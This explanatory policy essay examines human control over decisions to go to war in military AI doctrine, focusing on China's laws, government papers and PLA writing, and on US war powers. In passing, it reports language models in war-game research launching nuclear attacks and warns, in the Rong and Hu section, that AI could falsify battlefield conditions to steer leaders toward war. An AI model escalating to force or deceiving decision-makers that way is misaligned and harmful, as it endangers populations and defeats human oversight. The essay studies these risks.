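# Human control over the decision to start an armed conflict in national military AI doctrines

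## What deciding to start an armed conflict involves, and where AI enters

The decision to begin using armed force against another state or group usually lies with a few people: a head of government, a cabinet and sometimes a parliament, advised by generals and intelligence chiefs. Armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence and forecast what an adversary will do, and they can let machines run some defences faster than a person could. Many governments have promised in their military doctrine that humans will keep control of these systems. Doctrine here broadly means the directives, strategies, manuals and public declarations in which a state sets out how its forces will use AI. Most of it concerns weapons, and it is often unclear whether the promise also covers the decision to start a war.

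Toni Erskine, a political scientist at the Australian National University, and Steven Miller, who directs the international security programme at Harvard's Belfer Center, have built a research project around that gap. In *Computer says, “war”* (2026), they call for a shift in focus from the battlefield to the "war-room". They expect the risks already recognised in AI targeting, such as deference to whatever the machine produces, to arise in deliberation over starting a war too, where a mistake could do more harm.

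### Three decisions that debate often merges

Whether a state should fight at all is a political decision. The American and British governments made that decision before they invaded Iraq in 2003, and had to justify it in public afterwards.

Opening fire in a given incident is a separate decision, which a commander can make without a cabinet meeting. If an unidentified aircraft closes on a frigate in peacetime, for example, the captain has minutes at most to respond. The captain acts under rules of engagement, the orders that specify when, how and against whom forces may use force.

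The decision to strike a given target comes later still, once fighting has begun. An officer has to judge whether a particular building or vehicle is a lawful target. Most public argument about military AI concerns this decision, partly because Israel used software to recommend targets in Gaza.

These decisions differ in who makes them, how much time is available and which law applies. *Jus ad bellum*, the international law on when a state may use force, governs the decision to go to war, while international humanitarian law governs how the parties fight. The frigate captain's decision falls between the two. The shot is a tactical act, but if the other side takes it for an attack, it may start a war that no leader chose (inadvertent escalation). A rule written for one of these decisions does not necessarily apply to the others. For example, a military could require an officer to approve every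 target but have no rule on the software whose output persuaded the cabinet to fight.

### Six steps from warning to first shot

Suppose one state's satellites photograph a neighbour's missile launchers moving towards the border. Six steps separate that photograph from any shot, and different people normally act at each step.

The process begins with warning, when intelligence agencies and the crews who run radars and satellites notice that something has changed. This usually involves several organisations. The United States alone has 18 intelligence organisations, as Erskine and Miller point out, and they do not cooperate smoothly.

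The next stage is assessment, in which analysts and their chiefs try to work out what the movement means, such as whether it is an exercise, a bluff or the start of an attack. In *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States*, Deeks, Lubell and Murray (2018) list what a state has to establish. Before an attack, it needs to know how likely the threatened violence is. After one, it needs to know who was responsible, whether force is a necessary response and whether the response it is considering would be proportionate.

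Military planners, usually with diplomats and lawyers, then draw up options, which should include doing nothing. Deeks and colleagues write that a state that fears attack has to compare the damage it may suffer if it waits, the damage it would cause if it struck first unnecessarily, and the damage the enemy would inflict in return. They doubt that senior officials today make this comparison with anything like the rigour that is routine in health care.

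Authorisation belongs to whoever the constitution names, typically a head of state or government, who in some countries needs the legislature's consent. Most people mean this step when they speak of "the decision to go to war".

After a leader approves the use of force, a defence minister or a chief of staff delegates authority to the forces through orders. These orders allow commanders to act when stated conditions are met, and set limits on place, time and weapons. The first use of force then comes from a unit commander, a crew or an operator, or from a machine that one of them has switched on.

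The order of the steps is not fixed. Delegation often happens years before a crisis, in standing orders that let forces defend themselves. Under those orders, a unit facing a surprise attack can go from warning to first use of force in minutes, and the political leadership hears about it afterwards. When a government instead plans a war over many months, assessments and options go back and forth before anyone authorises action.

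### The minimum of law

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter prohibits member states from using or threatening force against another state's territory or political independence. The Charter has two express exceptions. Under Article 42, the Security Council may take military action after determining under Article 39 that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. Article 51 preserves member states' "inherent right" of self-defence if an armed attack occurs. Customary law also requires that force used in self-defence be necessary and proportionate.

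Lawyers have long disagreed about how early a state may act in self-defence. Many accept it before an attack if the need is, in the words US Secretary of State Daniel Webster used in 1842, "instant, overwhelming, and leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Others would let a state act in the last feasible window before an attack, especially against cyber operations or weapons of mass destruction. This disagreement matters for AI because the earlier the law lets a state act, the more its legal case depends on a forecast, and machine learning (software that finds patterns in data and uses them to make predictions) is designed to produce forecasts.

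Most commentators hold that Article 2(4) applies only where a state meant to use force. *Artificial Intelligence and the prohibition on the use of force* argues instead, from state practice, that responsibility is objective, so an unintended engagement by an AI system could still breach the prohibition.

The UN Charter's duties fall on states, while national constitutions determine who within a state may take it to war. In the United States, Congress has the power to declare war and the president commands the forces; in Australia, the executive can commit troops without a parliamentary vote. Whether those who hold this power may delegate the decision also varies by country. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, addresses this question in a 2024 article whose abstract appears in Practice Source's *Using Artificial Intelligence in Warfare Creates Constitutional Concerns,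 Argues Professor*. She advises any state that plans to give military systems significant autonomy to check first whether its own law on delegating force allows it.

### Two routes for AI

In June 2024 Erskine and Miller, in *AI and the Decision to Go to War*, set out two ways AI could influence the resort to force more directly than it does now. One is automated self-defence, in which a system works out and carries out a response without waiting for a person. The other is the decision support system, software that gathers or analyses information or recommends a course of action, while a person formally decides.

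Automated self-defence enters at the end of the six steps. A government delegates authority to a machine, which may then carry out the first use of force. Erskine and Miller give the examples of two states' autonomous underwater or aerial vehicles meeting and escalating, and of automatic responses to cyber attacks. Deeks and colleagues wrote in 2018 that existing automatic defences tended to be fixed systems that react to an incoming threat and limit the damage. They expected future systems that could draw on the resources of a whole armed force and counter-attack. In cyberspace, such a system would strike back at the attacker's machines instead of just cutting its own network off from them.

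Decision support enters at the first three steps and reaches the leader through them. An algorithm might estimate the odds that a neighbour's mobilisation will end in an attack, or work through a very large number of possible attacks and replies and estimate the probability of each outcome. In war games, models of the adversary's past behaviour could replace the officials who play the adversary. Deeks and colleagues were unsure whether enough accurate historical data existed to train such tools. Models have become far more capable since 2018, but this resolves only part of the concern, because wars are rare and older records are hard to find and often not in electronic form.

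AI already indirectly influences decisions to start a war, because leaders rely on intelligence and intelligence agencies use AI. Erskine and Miller also cite reports that the consultancy Rhombus Power, and contractors working with US special forces, have tested systems for anticipating an adversary's attacks. Those tests concern warning and assessment, and are not evidence that a leader has authorised a war on a machine's recommendation. Erskine and Miller nonetheless call more direct use "imminent and inevitable", because AI has spread through other kinds of high-stakes decision, states feel they must match their rivals, and technology companies now sell to defence ministries. These are reasonable grounds for expecting more direct use, but they do not show that it is inevitable, and Erskine and Miller concede that the proposal remains speculative.

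The two routes can also merge. Erskine and Miller note that the commercial models now entering American defence work will mostly serve as decision support. But once engineers connect such a model to command-and-control systems, the technical conditions exist for it to move from advising to acting. A government could make that change by altering a setting and some standing orders, with no new weapon to review.

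Four "complications" organise the project's research on both routes. Erskine, in *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, a policy report of August 2025, describes them briefly:

- AI may displace human judgment, with effects on deterrence and on unintended escalation. Deterrence assumes an opponent with human fears and human restraint, who can recognise a warning shot as a warning.
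- People may accept computer outputs without question (automation bias) and lose the habit of using their own expertise.
- Opaque algorithms may leave a state unable to explain why it went to war, which would damage the legitimacy of the decision at home and abroad.
- AI may change organisations and chains of command, for better or worse.

Two contributors to the same report, Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes, are more optimistic. They argue that AI analysis could help leaders in a nuclear crisis see that the other side is acting out of fear. Deeks and colleagues also thought that an algorithm able to explain its recommendations might help a state give a better account of its reasons.

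### In, on and out of the loop

Officials usually describe human control in terms of a loop. With a human in the loop, nothing happens until a person acts. With a human on the loop, the system chooses and carries out a course of action while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the system runs on its own once someone has set it up.

These terms suit the use of weapons better than the decision to start a war. Using a weapon involves a distinct act that someone can approve or halt, but several steps in a war decision do not. For example, an analyst who reads a machine's threat estimate does not approve or halt anything, yet the estimate may determine what the president is later told. Control therefore has to take a different form at each step.

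| Step | Where AI might come in | What a person would have to control |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Software flags unusual activity | What counts as an alarm, and who checks it against other evidence |
| Assessment | Software estimates an adversary's intentions | How much weight the estimate gets, and whether dissent reaches the top |
| Options | Software models or ranks courses of action | Which aims and options go into the model |
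| Authorisation | AI-based advice reaches the leader | The decision itself, with enough time and knowledge to refuse the advice |
| Delegation | Planners write conditions for force into a system | The conditions, their limits, and the power to withdraw them |
| First use of force | A system fires or launches a cyber operation | The single action if there is time, and otherwise only the earlier choice to switch the system on |

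A state can keep a human in the loop at authorisation and still have little control over the overall decision to go to war. Erskine and Miller make this point about nuclear weapons, but it applies more widely. They ask which humans are in the loop, whether the leader understands it, and whether there is only one loop. Rival agencies will probably build their own systems, so a leader in a crisis may face several AI-generated assessments that disagree, or one bland compromise between them. Leaders have never verified everything in an intelligence briefing themselves, but they could ask the analyst how he knew. With some AI systems, nobody may be able to give a useful answer to that question.

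Benjamin Zala, a contributor to Erskine's report, wants governments to assess the risks of AI in early warning as well as in launch orders, including in the warning systems of allies that have no nuclear weapons. A rule about who gives the launch order does not address false alarms from warning systems.

### Four questions to put to a doctrine

Texts on military AI differ in whether they cover the decision to start hostilities or only the use of weapons. Much of the diplomacy deals only with weapons, including the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons and General Assembly Resolution 78/241. The "Blueprint for Action", which 61 states supported at a summit in Seoul in September 2024, is broader. Erskine and Miller point to its references to miscalculation, escalation and a lower threshold for conflict, and to the UN Charter alongside humanitarian law, but they find that it only "inches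 into" the subject of resort to force.

Commitments to human control differ in how clearly they specify who must exercise it, and "humans" could mean a president or a lieutenant. In 2022 France, the United Kingdom and the United States pledged to "maintain human control" of nuclear decisions, a phrase that does not specify an office-holder. American nuclear planning guidance from 2024 is more exact, providing for a human in the loop for actions critical to informing and executing decisions "by the President". Such precision matters just as much outside nuclear policy. If a text requires only "a commander" to exercise judgment, a reader cannot infer that the head of government must authorise the war.

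The texts that govern or discuss military AI differ in how binding they are. A treaty binds the states that join it, and a statute binds a government until the legislature changes it. A ministry's directive binds the people under that ministry, which can usually rewrite it. The Seoul blueprint is not binding, and neither is an article by a serving officer in a military journal, although the article may reflect thinking within the officer's institution. Evidence on whether forces follow any of these texts is scarce because governments deliberate about war in secret.

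It matters whether a doctrine makes exceptions for self-defence, cyber operations and situations in which a person would be too slow. Deeks, in Erskine's report, urges senior leaders to give clear instructions on whether domestic law permits them to delegate force to autonomous systems and under what standards. An exemption for defensive systems may cover more than guns that shoot down incoming missiles, because self-defence is also the ground on which a state may lawfully fight another without first going to the Security Council. If the exemption extends to counter-attacks, a machine could take the state into a war even if everyone involved complied with the doctrine.

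## China: who decides on war, and what its government and military authors say about machines

Article 62 of China's Constitution gives the legislature, the National People's Congress, the power to "decide on questions of war and peace" (NPC Observer's English translation, *PRC Constitution (2018)*, 2023). The Congress normally meets once a year. Between sessions, its Standing Committee can decide to proclaim a state of war, but only if China suffers an armed attack or a treaty obliges it to help defend another state against aggression. The president then proclaims the state of war in accordance with the two bodies' decisions.

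Read literally, these articles require the full Congress to decide on an unprovoked war. It can hold an interim session if the Standing Committee or more than a fifth of the delegates want one. But a state of war is a legal status, and none of the articles requires China to proclaim one before sending troops into action. China invaded Vietnam in February 1979 without proclaiming a state of war, and called the campaign a counterattack in self-defence.

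The Central Military Commission (CMC) commands the armed forces. Its chairperson has overall responsibility for its work and answers to the Congress and the Standing Committee. The Standing Committee revised the National Defense Law in December 2020. Under the English text in China Daily, *Law of the People's Republic of China on National Defense* (2020), the CMC decides military strategy and operational guidelines, issues orders, and sets the tasks of the theatre commands, the regional headquarters that would run a war. It can also put motions to the Congress or the Standing Committee, so a formal proposal to go to war could come from the CMC.

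Under China's amended national defence law, the State Council, China's cabinet, has no part in commanding troops or deciding strategy. It keeps responsibility for defence research and the economic side of mobilisation, and shares conscription and the administration of border defence with the CMC. JURIST's *China amended national defense law takes effect* (2021) overstated the change when it reported that the revision gave the CMC overall responsibility for defence activities, a role the two bodies had shared.

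The law sets a lower threshold for mobilisation than the Constitution sets for a Standing Committee proclamation of war. Under Article 47, in the text published by China Daily, the state mobilises when sovereignty, territory, security or "development interests" are threatened, even if there has been no attack. A neighbouring state that saw the mobilisation might respond before it knew what China intended.

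### What Party command adds

Article 21 of the defence law puts the armed forces under the Communist Party's leadership (English text in China Justice Observer, *Law of China on National Defense*). In practice this matters more than the division of powers in the Constitution. The Party and the state each have a Central Military Commission, with the same members. Xi Jinping chairs both, leads the Party and is president. A decision to fight would therefore almost certainly come from Xi and a few senior Party figures, and the National People's Congress would give it legal form if they wanted that. How they would deliberate is secret.

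Of the six steps from warning to first shot, Chinese law is clearest about authorisation and delegation. The Congress, its Standing Committee and the president have the formal authority. The CMC gives the orders under what Article 16 calls the "CMC Chairman responsibility system", which concentrates military decisions in one person. Article 31 puts the CMC in charge of border, sea and air defence and of "other critical security domains", and Article 30 names outer space, electromagnetic space and cyberspace as examples. An incident in any of these could turn into fighting long before the legislature met.

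The law's chapter on the powers of state bodies does not mention AI or specify who checks warnings, assesses them or draws up options. The law gives power over war to people (a congress and a chairman), so nobody could lawfully hand the proclamation of war to a machine. But the chapter does not limit what software may advise the chairman or what the CMC may delegate in standing orders to a unit or an automated system.

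### Three government papers on military AI

China's government has explained its position on military AI mainly in papers for foreign readers. In 2021 Chinese diplomats submitted the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* to a conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that restricts landmines, blinding lasers and other weapons. In 2022 China submitted its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* to that treaty's expert group on autonomous weapons. In November 2025 the government issued a white paper on arms control that includes a passage on military AI. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs carries the white paper in English.

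The table puts the four questions from the previous section to each of them.

| Paper | Does it cover starting a war? | Who must keep control? | Whom does it bind? | What does it leave out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position paper, 2021 | Yes, as a limit on what states may use AI for | "Countries" | Nobody; it is a diplomatic proposal | A war that a government regards as self-defence |
| Working paper, 2022 | Only in a line on preventing unintended escalation | "Human beings", of no stated rank | Nobody, though it proposes a treaty ban | Autonomy outside the "killing chain", such as reconnaissance |
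| White paper, 2025 | No; it covers weapons and the outcome of wars | "Human beings", of no stated rank | Nobody directly; it states government policy | AI that advises rather than fires |

The 2021 paper comes closest to addressing the decision to go to war. According to the summary in China Justice Observer's *China to Regulate Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, the ministry called on countries never to use military AI "as a tool to start a war or pursue hegemony". This limits the purposes for which a government may use military AI, but not how it decides to go to war. A leader who accepted the rule could still rely on software to conclude that war was unavoidable, because he would believe the other side had started it. The Chinese account of 1979 shows how easily a government reaches that view.

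The white paper contains the firmest statements on human control. In it, the government writes that "human primacy must be upheld", that human beings must take "the ultimate responsibility", and that it is essential that "all relevant weapons systems are under human control to prevent unauthorized actions". The government also wants people rather than weapons to be "the decisive element for the outcome of a war".

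That last phrase is about who wins a war, not who starts it. The words about unauthorised actions suggest that the government wants human control so that weapons do only what the leadership has approved. If the CMC had issued standing orders for an automated system to return fire, its fire would be authorised, and China could enter a war this way without breaching the white paper.

The white paper's passage on military AI lists drone swarms, intelligent weapon platforms and "AI-assisted systems" among the developments that worry other countries. Its sentence on human control, however, covers only weapons systems, which excludes software that estimates an enemy's intentions. The passage on cybersecurity promises "all necessary measures" against attacks on critical infrastructure. It does not mention human control or specify whether a program that strikes back at an attacker's computers would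 count as a weapons system.

Chinese officials' wording varies. China's *Working paper* (2025), which its diplomats submitted under the conventional weapons treaty in the same month as the white paper, gives "people centered" and "AI for good" as its principles for military AI and does not use the phrase "human control". The leadership has been more exact about nuclear weapons. In 2024, Xi agreed with President Biden that human beings should make decisions about their use.

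None of these papers is binding on Chinese troops, because the defence law gives the Central Military Commission (CMC) the power to write military regulations, and neither the Foreign Ministry nor the State Council commands troops. The CMC may well have issued rules that match the white paper, but its operational rules are not public.

### How little the 2022 ban would cover

In the 2022 paper China proposed to divide autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which a treaty would prohibit, and "acceptable" ones, which each state would regulate for itself. It listed five characteristics of an unacceptable weapon:

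1. It carries enough of a payload to kill.
2. No human intervenes or has control at any point while it carries out its task.
3. Nobody can stop it once it has started.
4. It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
5. It learns from its surroundings and expands its own capabilities beyond what humans expect.

The proposed ban applies only to weapons "with all of the five characteristics", so it does not cover a weapon that lacks any one of them. For example, a navy might station armed drones around a disputed reef and program them to sink any foreign warship that crosses a line. These drones have two of the five characteristics, because they can kill and no person approves the attack. They lack the other three, because their operators can recall them, they attack only warships, and their software does not change in the field. The proposed treaty would therefore not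 ban them, even though they could fire the first shots of a war.

A state could sign a ban based on this definition and give up almost nothing. An armed force would probably not want a weapon that meets the definition, because a device that kills regardless of target and that nobody can switch off would endanger the side that launched it. International humanitarian law already forbids weapons that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians.

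*CCW Report, Vol. 10, No. 6*, published by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the Geneva talks, also reads the five characteristics as a package. It contrasts them with other proposals that would outlaw lethal weapons operating completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, which corresponds roughly to China's second characteristic alone. China's position has been stable. A forum post, *China's position on autonomous weapons*, quotes nearly identical wording from 2018 and calls the definition "somewhat narrow", which is an understatement.

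The paper describes the characteristics as "not limited to" these five and invites more specific criteria for autonomy and for evolution, so China can answer that the list is a starting point. But because a weapon must meet every condition to be banned, adding a sixth would narrow the ban further unless states also dropped that requirement.

The Chinese paper allows an acceptable weapon to have "a high degree of autonomy" so long as it is "always under human control", which China explains as being secure and reliable, complying with humanitarian law, and being open to suspension by people at any time. This is a weaker form of control than many readers would expect, because people must be able to stop the weapon but need not approve each attack. Some weapons also fit neither the acceptable nor the unacceptable category. For example, a missile that picks out enemy ships accurately but cannot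 be recalled after launch is not acceptable, since people cannot suspend it, but it doesn't meet the definition of unacceptable either, since it does not kill indiscriminately.

China argues in the paper that autonomy outside the "killing chain", for example in drones that collect intelligence, raises no humanitarian concerns however advanced it is. This may be the paper's most important line for the decision to start a war. The argument is reasonable if the worry is a drone shooting the wrong person, but it leaves out the risk that a reconnaissance system misclassifies an exercise as an invasion and its report reaches the leadership. Elsewhere in the paper, China asks that military AI help prevent "escalation of unintended conflicts", but it attaches no rule to that aim.

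### Intelligentized warfare, and what a newspaper column is worth

Officers of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, write about these questions more freely than diplomats do. In their account, mechanized warfare replaced muscle with engines, informatized warfare then networked the machines so that forces could collect information and deny it to the enemy, and intelligentized warfare, the PLA's term for war shaped by AI, comes next. Xi officially endorsed the idea in October 2017, when he told the Party congress that the PLA would speed up "military intelligentization".

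*The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (Pollpeter and Kerrigan, 2021) is the best survey of this writing in English. It was produced by analysts at CNA, an American research institute with long ties to the US Navy, and covers 52 articles that six Chinese outlets published between Xi's speech and December 2020. *PLA Daily*, the military's official newspaper, published 69 percent of them, and authors at the Academy of Military Sciences, the PLA's highest research institute, wrote more than a quarter. Few of the articles define intelligentized warfare. One that does describes AI being used to "enhance, extend, and replace human intelligence", and it is the idea of replacing human intelligence that is disputed.

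A column in *PLA Daily* is weak evidence of doctrine. Editors check that it fits military and Party positions, so it shows what an officer may say in public, but not what the PLA has decided. When two officers contradict each other in the newspaper, as they do on AI, the most likely explanation is that the PLA had not settled the matter. Pollpeter and Kerrigan reach the same conclusion. Some columnists are also poorly informed about technology. Lu Shaode, one of the writers in the survey, cited media reports that the US military had forced Iraqi insurgents to surrender in 2007 with a brain-control weapon and that Russia had a "zombie gun".

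The 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy* carries more weight because it is a textbook for senior officers, produced by the PLA's National Defense University, and an editorial team is responsible for it. But it teaches officers how to think about war, not what they are permitted to do in one. The CMC's own documents, such as the outline for joint operations it issued on a trial basis in November 2020, are the closest to what a Western army calls doctrine, and they remain unpublished.

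An official paper such as the 2025 white paper is the best evidence of what the government is willing to be held to abroad, but its general wording, chosen for a diplomatic audience, makes it poor evidence of how units operate. The columns show how Chinese officers justify keeping people in command, which lets readers judge how well those arguments would hold up as machines improve.

### Humans in command, at least at the top

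Pollpeter and Kerrigan found that most of the writers expect humans to stay in command of autonomous systems at the strategic level and to exert only limited control at the tactical level. The two analysts describe strategic command as "determining when to initiate combat, developing plans, and deciding when to disengage". Combining humans and machines was among the most common themes, appearing in 34 of the 52 articles.

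The American analysts cite no particular article for this apparent consensus that people start and end wars. The wording is theirs, and "combat" may mean a battle rather than a war. The closest to a direct statement by a Chinese author is in an article by Li Xu, which the website of the Party journal *Qiushi* carried in October 2019. Li wanted commanders "at all levels" to decide in person, to "make the determination to begin operations" and to issue the orders. Li added that giving machines total autonomy would be "a disaster for the whole human race". This rule covers a captain as much as a head of state, so Li was writing about the start of operations in general, and the decision to go to war is at most one case of it.

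Below the strategic level the writers disagree about how much to let go:

- Li Xu accepts that autonomous systems may one day run without human control, but would leave it to people to decide when and how to use them.
- Wei Dong and Kai Gao, in *China National Defense*, in June 2019, would have people choose targets, assign missions and define success. The weapons would then scout, strike and assess the damage on their own.
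- Fu Wanjuan, Yang Wenzhe and Xu Chunlei, in *PLA Daily*, in January 2020, would limit people to setting goals and supplying the software and data.

Pollpeter and Kerrigan also report an article that favours human control at every stage, from observing the enemy to acting. This is the strictest view in their survey, but its author can't be identified because the footnote cites a book chapter about Chinese migrants, evidently by mistake.

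A later *PLA Daily* article, from 31 December 2024, summed up the majority view as "humans plan and AI executes", according to a South China Morning Post report that The Star carried in January 2025 as *China's military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield*. In this model, which the report says the PLA prefers, machines would analyse data and suggest actions, and commanders would make the final decisions. The article accepts that AI can also help with planning, for example through simulations.

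The report covers command on the battlefield and does not address the decision to go to war. Even on the battlefield, the slogan guarantees less human control than it seems to, because executing a plan includes opening fire. A plan that told autonomous vessels to respond to an intrusion would satisfy "humans plan", but a machine would still take the first shot. The article insists that final decisions rest with commanders, which would rule this out if the final decision is the shot, but not if it is the plan. It also notes that even advanced air and missile defence systems "typically" rely on a human operator for the final decision, which leaves room for exceptions.

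### Why people should stay in command

Chinese writers most often appeal to Mao, who argued in 1938 that people, not things, decide wars. Some writers in the CNA survey openly cite this teaching when they call humans the "decisive factor". Zhao Yun and Zhang Huang wrote in *China Social Sciences Today* in July 2018 that the role of humans as the leading factor in war "will never change", however intelligent combat robots become. The 2025 white paper expresses the same idea in diplomatic language.

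Mao made the claim to explain how a poorly armed force could defeat a better-equipped one through morale, political conviction and popular support. It does not follow that a person must approve each shot, or each war. Several writers make a weaker argument, that people will always matter because they have to design, produce and manage the machines. That would be true even of a weapon that could start a war on its own. Officers writing in Party newspapers also have little to gain by contradicting Mao, so they may repeat the claim as much out of convention as belief.

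A second argument is that machines lack creativity. Li Xu writes that they cannot imitate the flexible strategy with which the PLA says it repeatedly beat stronger enemies. The December 2024 article adds that AI works within fixed algorithmic boundaries and that its responses often lack originality. Other writers assign the science of war to machines and the art of war to people.

This argument depends on what machines can currently do. Li Minghai, writing in *PLA Daily* in January 2019, drew the opposite lesson from the 2016 match in which Google's AlphaGo program beat the champion Lee Sedol at Go, a game that had seemed to require human intuition. Six years later, two professors at the National Defense University acknowledged in the same newspaper that language models can offer views of their own, "not without originality". An officer who keeps people in command because they are more inventive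 than machines has a reason to give machines command once that is no longer true. Pollpeter and Kerrigan wrote that the degree of human control Chinese military authors want may change as AI advances.

Responsibility is a better reason for human control. According to the December 2024 article, AI cannot reflect on its actions or answer for them, and commanders should have the last word partly because nobody can see inside the "black box". Even a more capable machine could not answer for its actions, because a state cannot meaningfully put software on trial or remove it from office. The argument is stronger for starting a war than for striking a target, since far more people can demand an explanation. It is weaker in China because the CMC chairman formally answers to a Congress that his own Party controls.

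The Party's control of the army is probably the most important reason for China's leaders to keep the decision to go to war in their own hands, though none of the arguments in the survey quite states it. A leadership that insists on commanding the army will not want a machine, or an officer using one, to start a war without authorisation. The defence law concentrates authority in the chairman, and the white paper justifies human control as a guard against unauthorised action. On this reasoning, China's leaders would keep the decision even if columnists recommended giving it up.

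The same motive could also favour automation at lower levels of command, because leaders who doubt their officers may find software more obedient. The PLA has a stock phrase for its officers' failings, the "five incapables". Pollpeter and Kerrigan looked for proposals to remedy these failings with AI and found none in the 52 articles. Party control is therefore a good reason to expect a human at the authorisation step, but a much weaker reason to expect one at delegation or first use.

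### Writers who expect combat too fast for people

A minority in the survey thinks that machines will eventually take over. They usually argue from the "OODA loop", the American strategist John Boyd's term for the cycle in which a fighter observes, orients, decides and acts. Whoever completes the cycle faster has the advantage. In *PLA Daily* in June 2019, Chai Shan expected AI command systems to complete it so quickly and so well that they would replace people. Some writers speak of decisions in milliseconds or even nanoseconds.

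In December 2019, Chen Xiaonan and Cong Hanwen wrote in *PLA Daily* that they expected weapons with "higher-level AI" to take sole charge of coordinating operations, setting the pace of battle and making decisions. Li Minghai expected machines, which now support human decisions, to make the decisions themselves, with humans in a supporting role. Dong Jianmin, writing in *China National Defense* in June 2019, kept people in the chain of command but thought the battlefield would change faster than "the human brain" could process.

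Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the Chinese military, made this prospect known to English-language readers in *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), a report for the Center for a New American Security. The "singularity" in the title, a term she took from Chinese military writers, is the point at which human minds can no longer keep up with the pace of combat between machines.

These authors make a good case for automation where the fighting is that fast. A crew cannot discuss each missile in a salvo, and a force whose opponents have automated their defences will feel pressure to do the same. Their case is much weaker for the decision to go to war. Governments usually have days or months to make it, and taking another hour seldom loses them the war. Li Minghai does write of the "strategic decision-making" of neural networks, but his example is a board-game program that never had to decide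 whether to start a game.

Strategic and tactical decisions can still merge, for example if machines respond to an incident at sea within seconds. Pollpeter and Kerrigan's CNA survey describes articles that leave strategy to people and tactics to machines. As described there, none of these articles explains what would keep a tactical exchange from starting a war.

Several authors expect AI to make war more likely for other reasons. Zhao and Zhang reasoned that cheap robots reduce the casualties and expense of fighting, as did Chen Dongheng in *Study Times* in March 2020. A few writers disagree, and compare the destructive power of AI-enabled weapons to that of nuclear war. Wang Ronghui, writing for *China Military Online* in April 2019, described autonomous weapons that could lie in wait across a wide area before a surprise attack. An article on the same site that December called the ability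 to strike first the "eternal winning mechanism" of warfare.

Pollpeter and Kerrigan infer that the PLA may seek a first-mover advantage against the United States during an armed conflict, and note that its strategy of "active defence" already allows for first strikes and possibly for pre-emption. Their inference about Chinese intentions goes further than newspaper columns can support, but it is plausible as an account of the pressures on a leader. If striking first brings a large advantage, the leader has less time to make a good decision.

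### Rong and Hu on general AI and the start of wars

*Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025), published in *PLA Daily* on 21 January 2025, is the most searching Chinese discussion of that pressure. It considers artificial general intelligence, meaning AI on a par with human intelligence. The article is a newspaper column in a long-running series on intelligentized warfare. Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng both belong to the College of Joint Operations at the National Defense University, which trains the PLA's most senior commanders and is directly under the CMC. Hu, a professor who has held the rank of major general, was chief designer of the PLA's first large-scale computer wargaming system and knows more than most columnists about how machines model wars.

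Rong and Hu start from the historian Geoffrey Blainey's argument that wars come from mistaken assessments of strength or will. If so, an AI that estimates both more accurately should make wars rarer. They accept that AI can prevent many miscalculations, but give three reasons why wars would continue. First, some wars do not come from miscalculation. Second, AI systems are opaque and unpredictable, and people have little experience of using them in war, which adds an "artificial intelligence fog" to the ordinary fog of war. Third, a leader with very good predictions may become overconfident and take a desperate gamble.

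They also argue that if AI favours the attacker, the best defence becomes attacking first, which raises the risk of war. This argument is familiar in the West, where it has been made about many earlier weapons. It is notable here because two professors at China's top military academy are applying it to a technology their own service is pursuing, in that service's newspaper.

Rong and Hu describe a dilemma over whether commanders should give AI the authority to fire intelligent weapons, and they leave it unresolved. They write that withholding this authority would make the weapons a much weaker deterrent, because an enemy fears a system that responds instantly and without hesitation, but granting it would let machines with no stake in human life decide who lives. They mention research in which language models playing a war game launched nuclear attacks even from a neutral posture. They also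 cite Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, who has said he knows of no case in which something less intelligent controlled something more intelligent.

The first half of the dilemma may be overstated. A threat to retaliate can deter even if a person takes some minutes to carry it out, provided the forces survive that long. If they might not, there is real pressure to delegate the decision, though more for retaliation than for starting a war.

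Rong and Hu support human control in general terms. They write that nobody can outsource "all ethical, political, and decision-making questions to AI", and that AI must stay under human control because people may misuse it in moments of passion or impulse. This reason is unusual, since most of the other Chinese authors want people in command to guard against the failings of machines. Rong and Hu want AI supervised partly because of the failings of people, but it is not obvious who would supervise a leader acting on impulse.

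They also warn of a danger that a rule about who gives the order would not prevent. An AI that generates convincing language and images could falsify battlefield conditions, shape public opinion before a conflict begins, and give whoever controls the AI power over the will to wage war. They cite the historian Yuval Noah Harari's point that computers would not need to send out killer robots if they could get humans to pull the trigger. In that case, a human would still make the decision for war, and the Congress could vote for it and the chairman could sign the order, but control would already have been lost when the situation was assessed.

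The article's English translator found no follow-up to it. By the translator's account, Chinese military writing in 2025 and 2026 turned to practical matters such as procurement, deploying models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and fitting AI into command and intelligence networks. AI would reach leaders through these systems, and officers appear to be working on them without taking the question of firing authority further than Rong and Hu did.

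## The United States: war powers, weapons directives and targeting doctrine

The US Constitution splits the decision to go to war between Congress and the president. Article I gives Congress the power to declare war, and Article II makes the president commander in chief. The drafters first wrote that Congress would "make" war, then changed the verb to "declare" so that a president could repel a sudden attack without waiting for a vote.

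Congress last declared war in 1942. It has authorised some later wars by ordinary statute, including the invasion of Iraq in 2003, but presidents have started others on their own authority, as in Korea in 1950 and Libya in 2011. Robert Dohrman, writing in a Harvard law journal, notes that attempts to reclaim some of this power from presidents have failed, partly because courts are rarely willing to intervene.

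According to *War Powers and the Return of Major Power Conflict*, an article in the University of Chicago Legal Forum, government lawyers judge whether a president needs approval from Congress by the expected nature, scope and duration of the operation, and they treat national self-defence as a matter for the president alone. In a 2011 opinion on Libya, the Justice Department added that an operation usually amounts to war only if it is prolonged and substantial and exposes American personnel to significant risk.

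Congress tried to limit this practice in 1973 with the War Powers Resolution, which it passed over President Nixon's veto. A president who sends forces into hostilities, or into a situation where hostilities are imminent, must report to Congress within 48 hours. The president must stop using those forces within 60 days of the report's due date unless Congress has declared war, authorised the operation, extended the deadline or been unable to meet because of an attack on the country. The president can take another 30 days if the troops need the time to withdraw safely.

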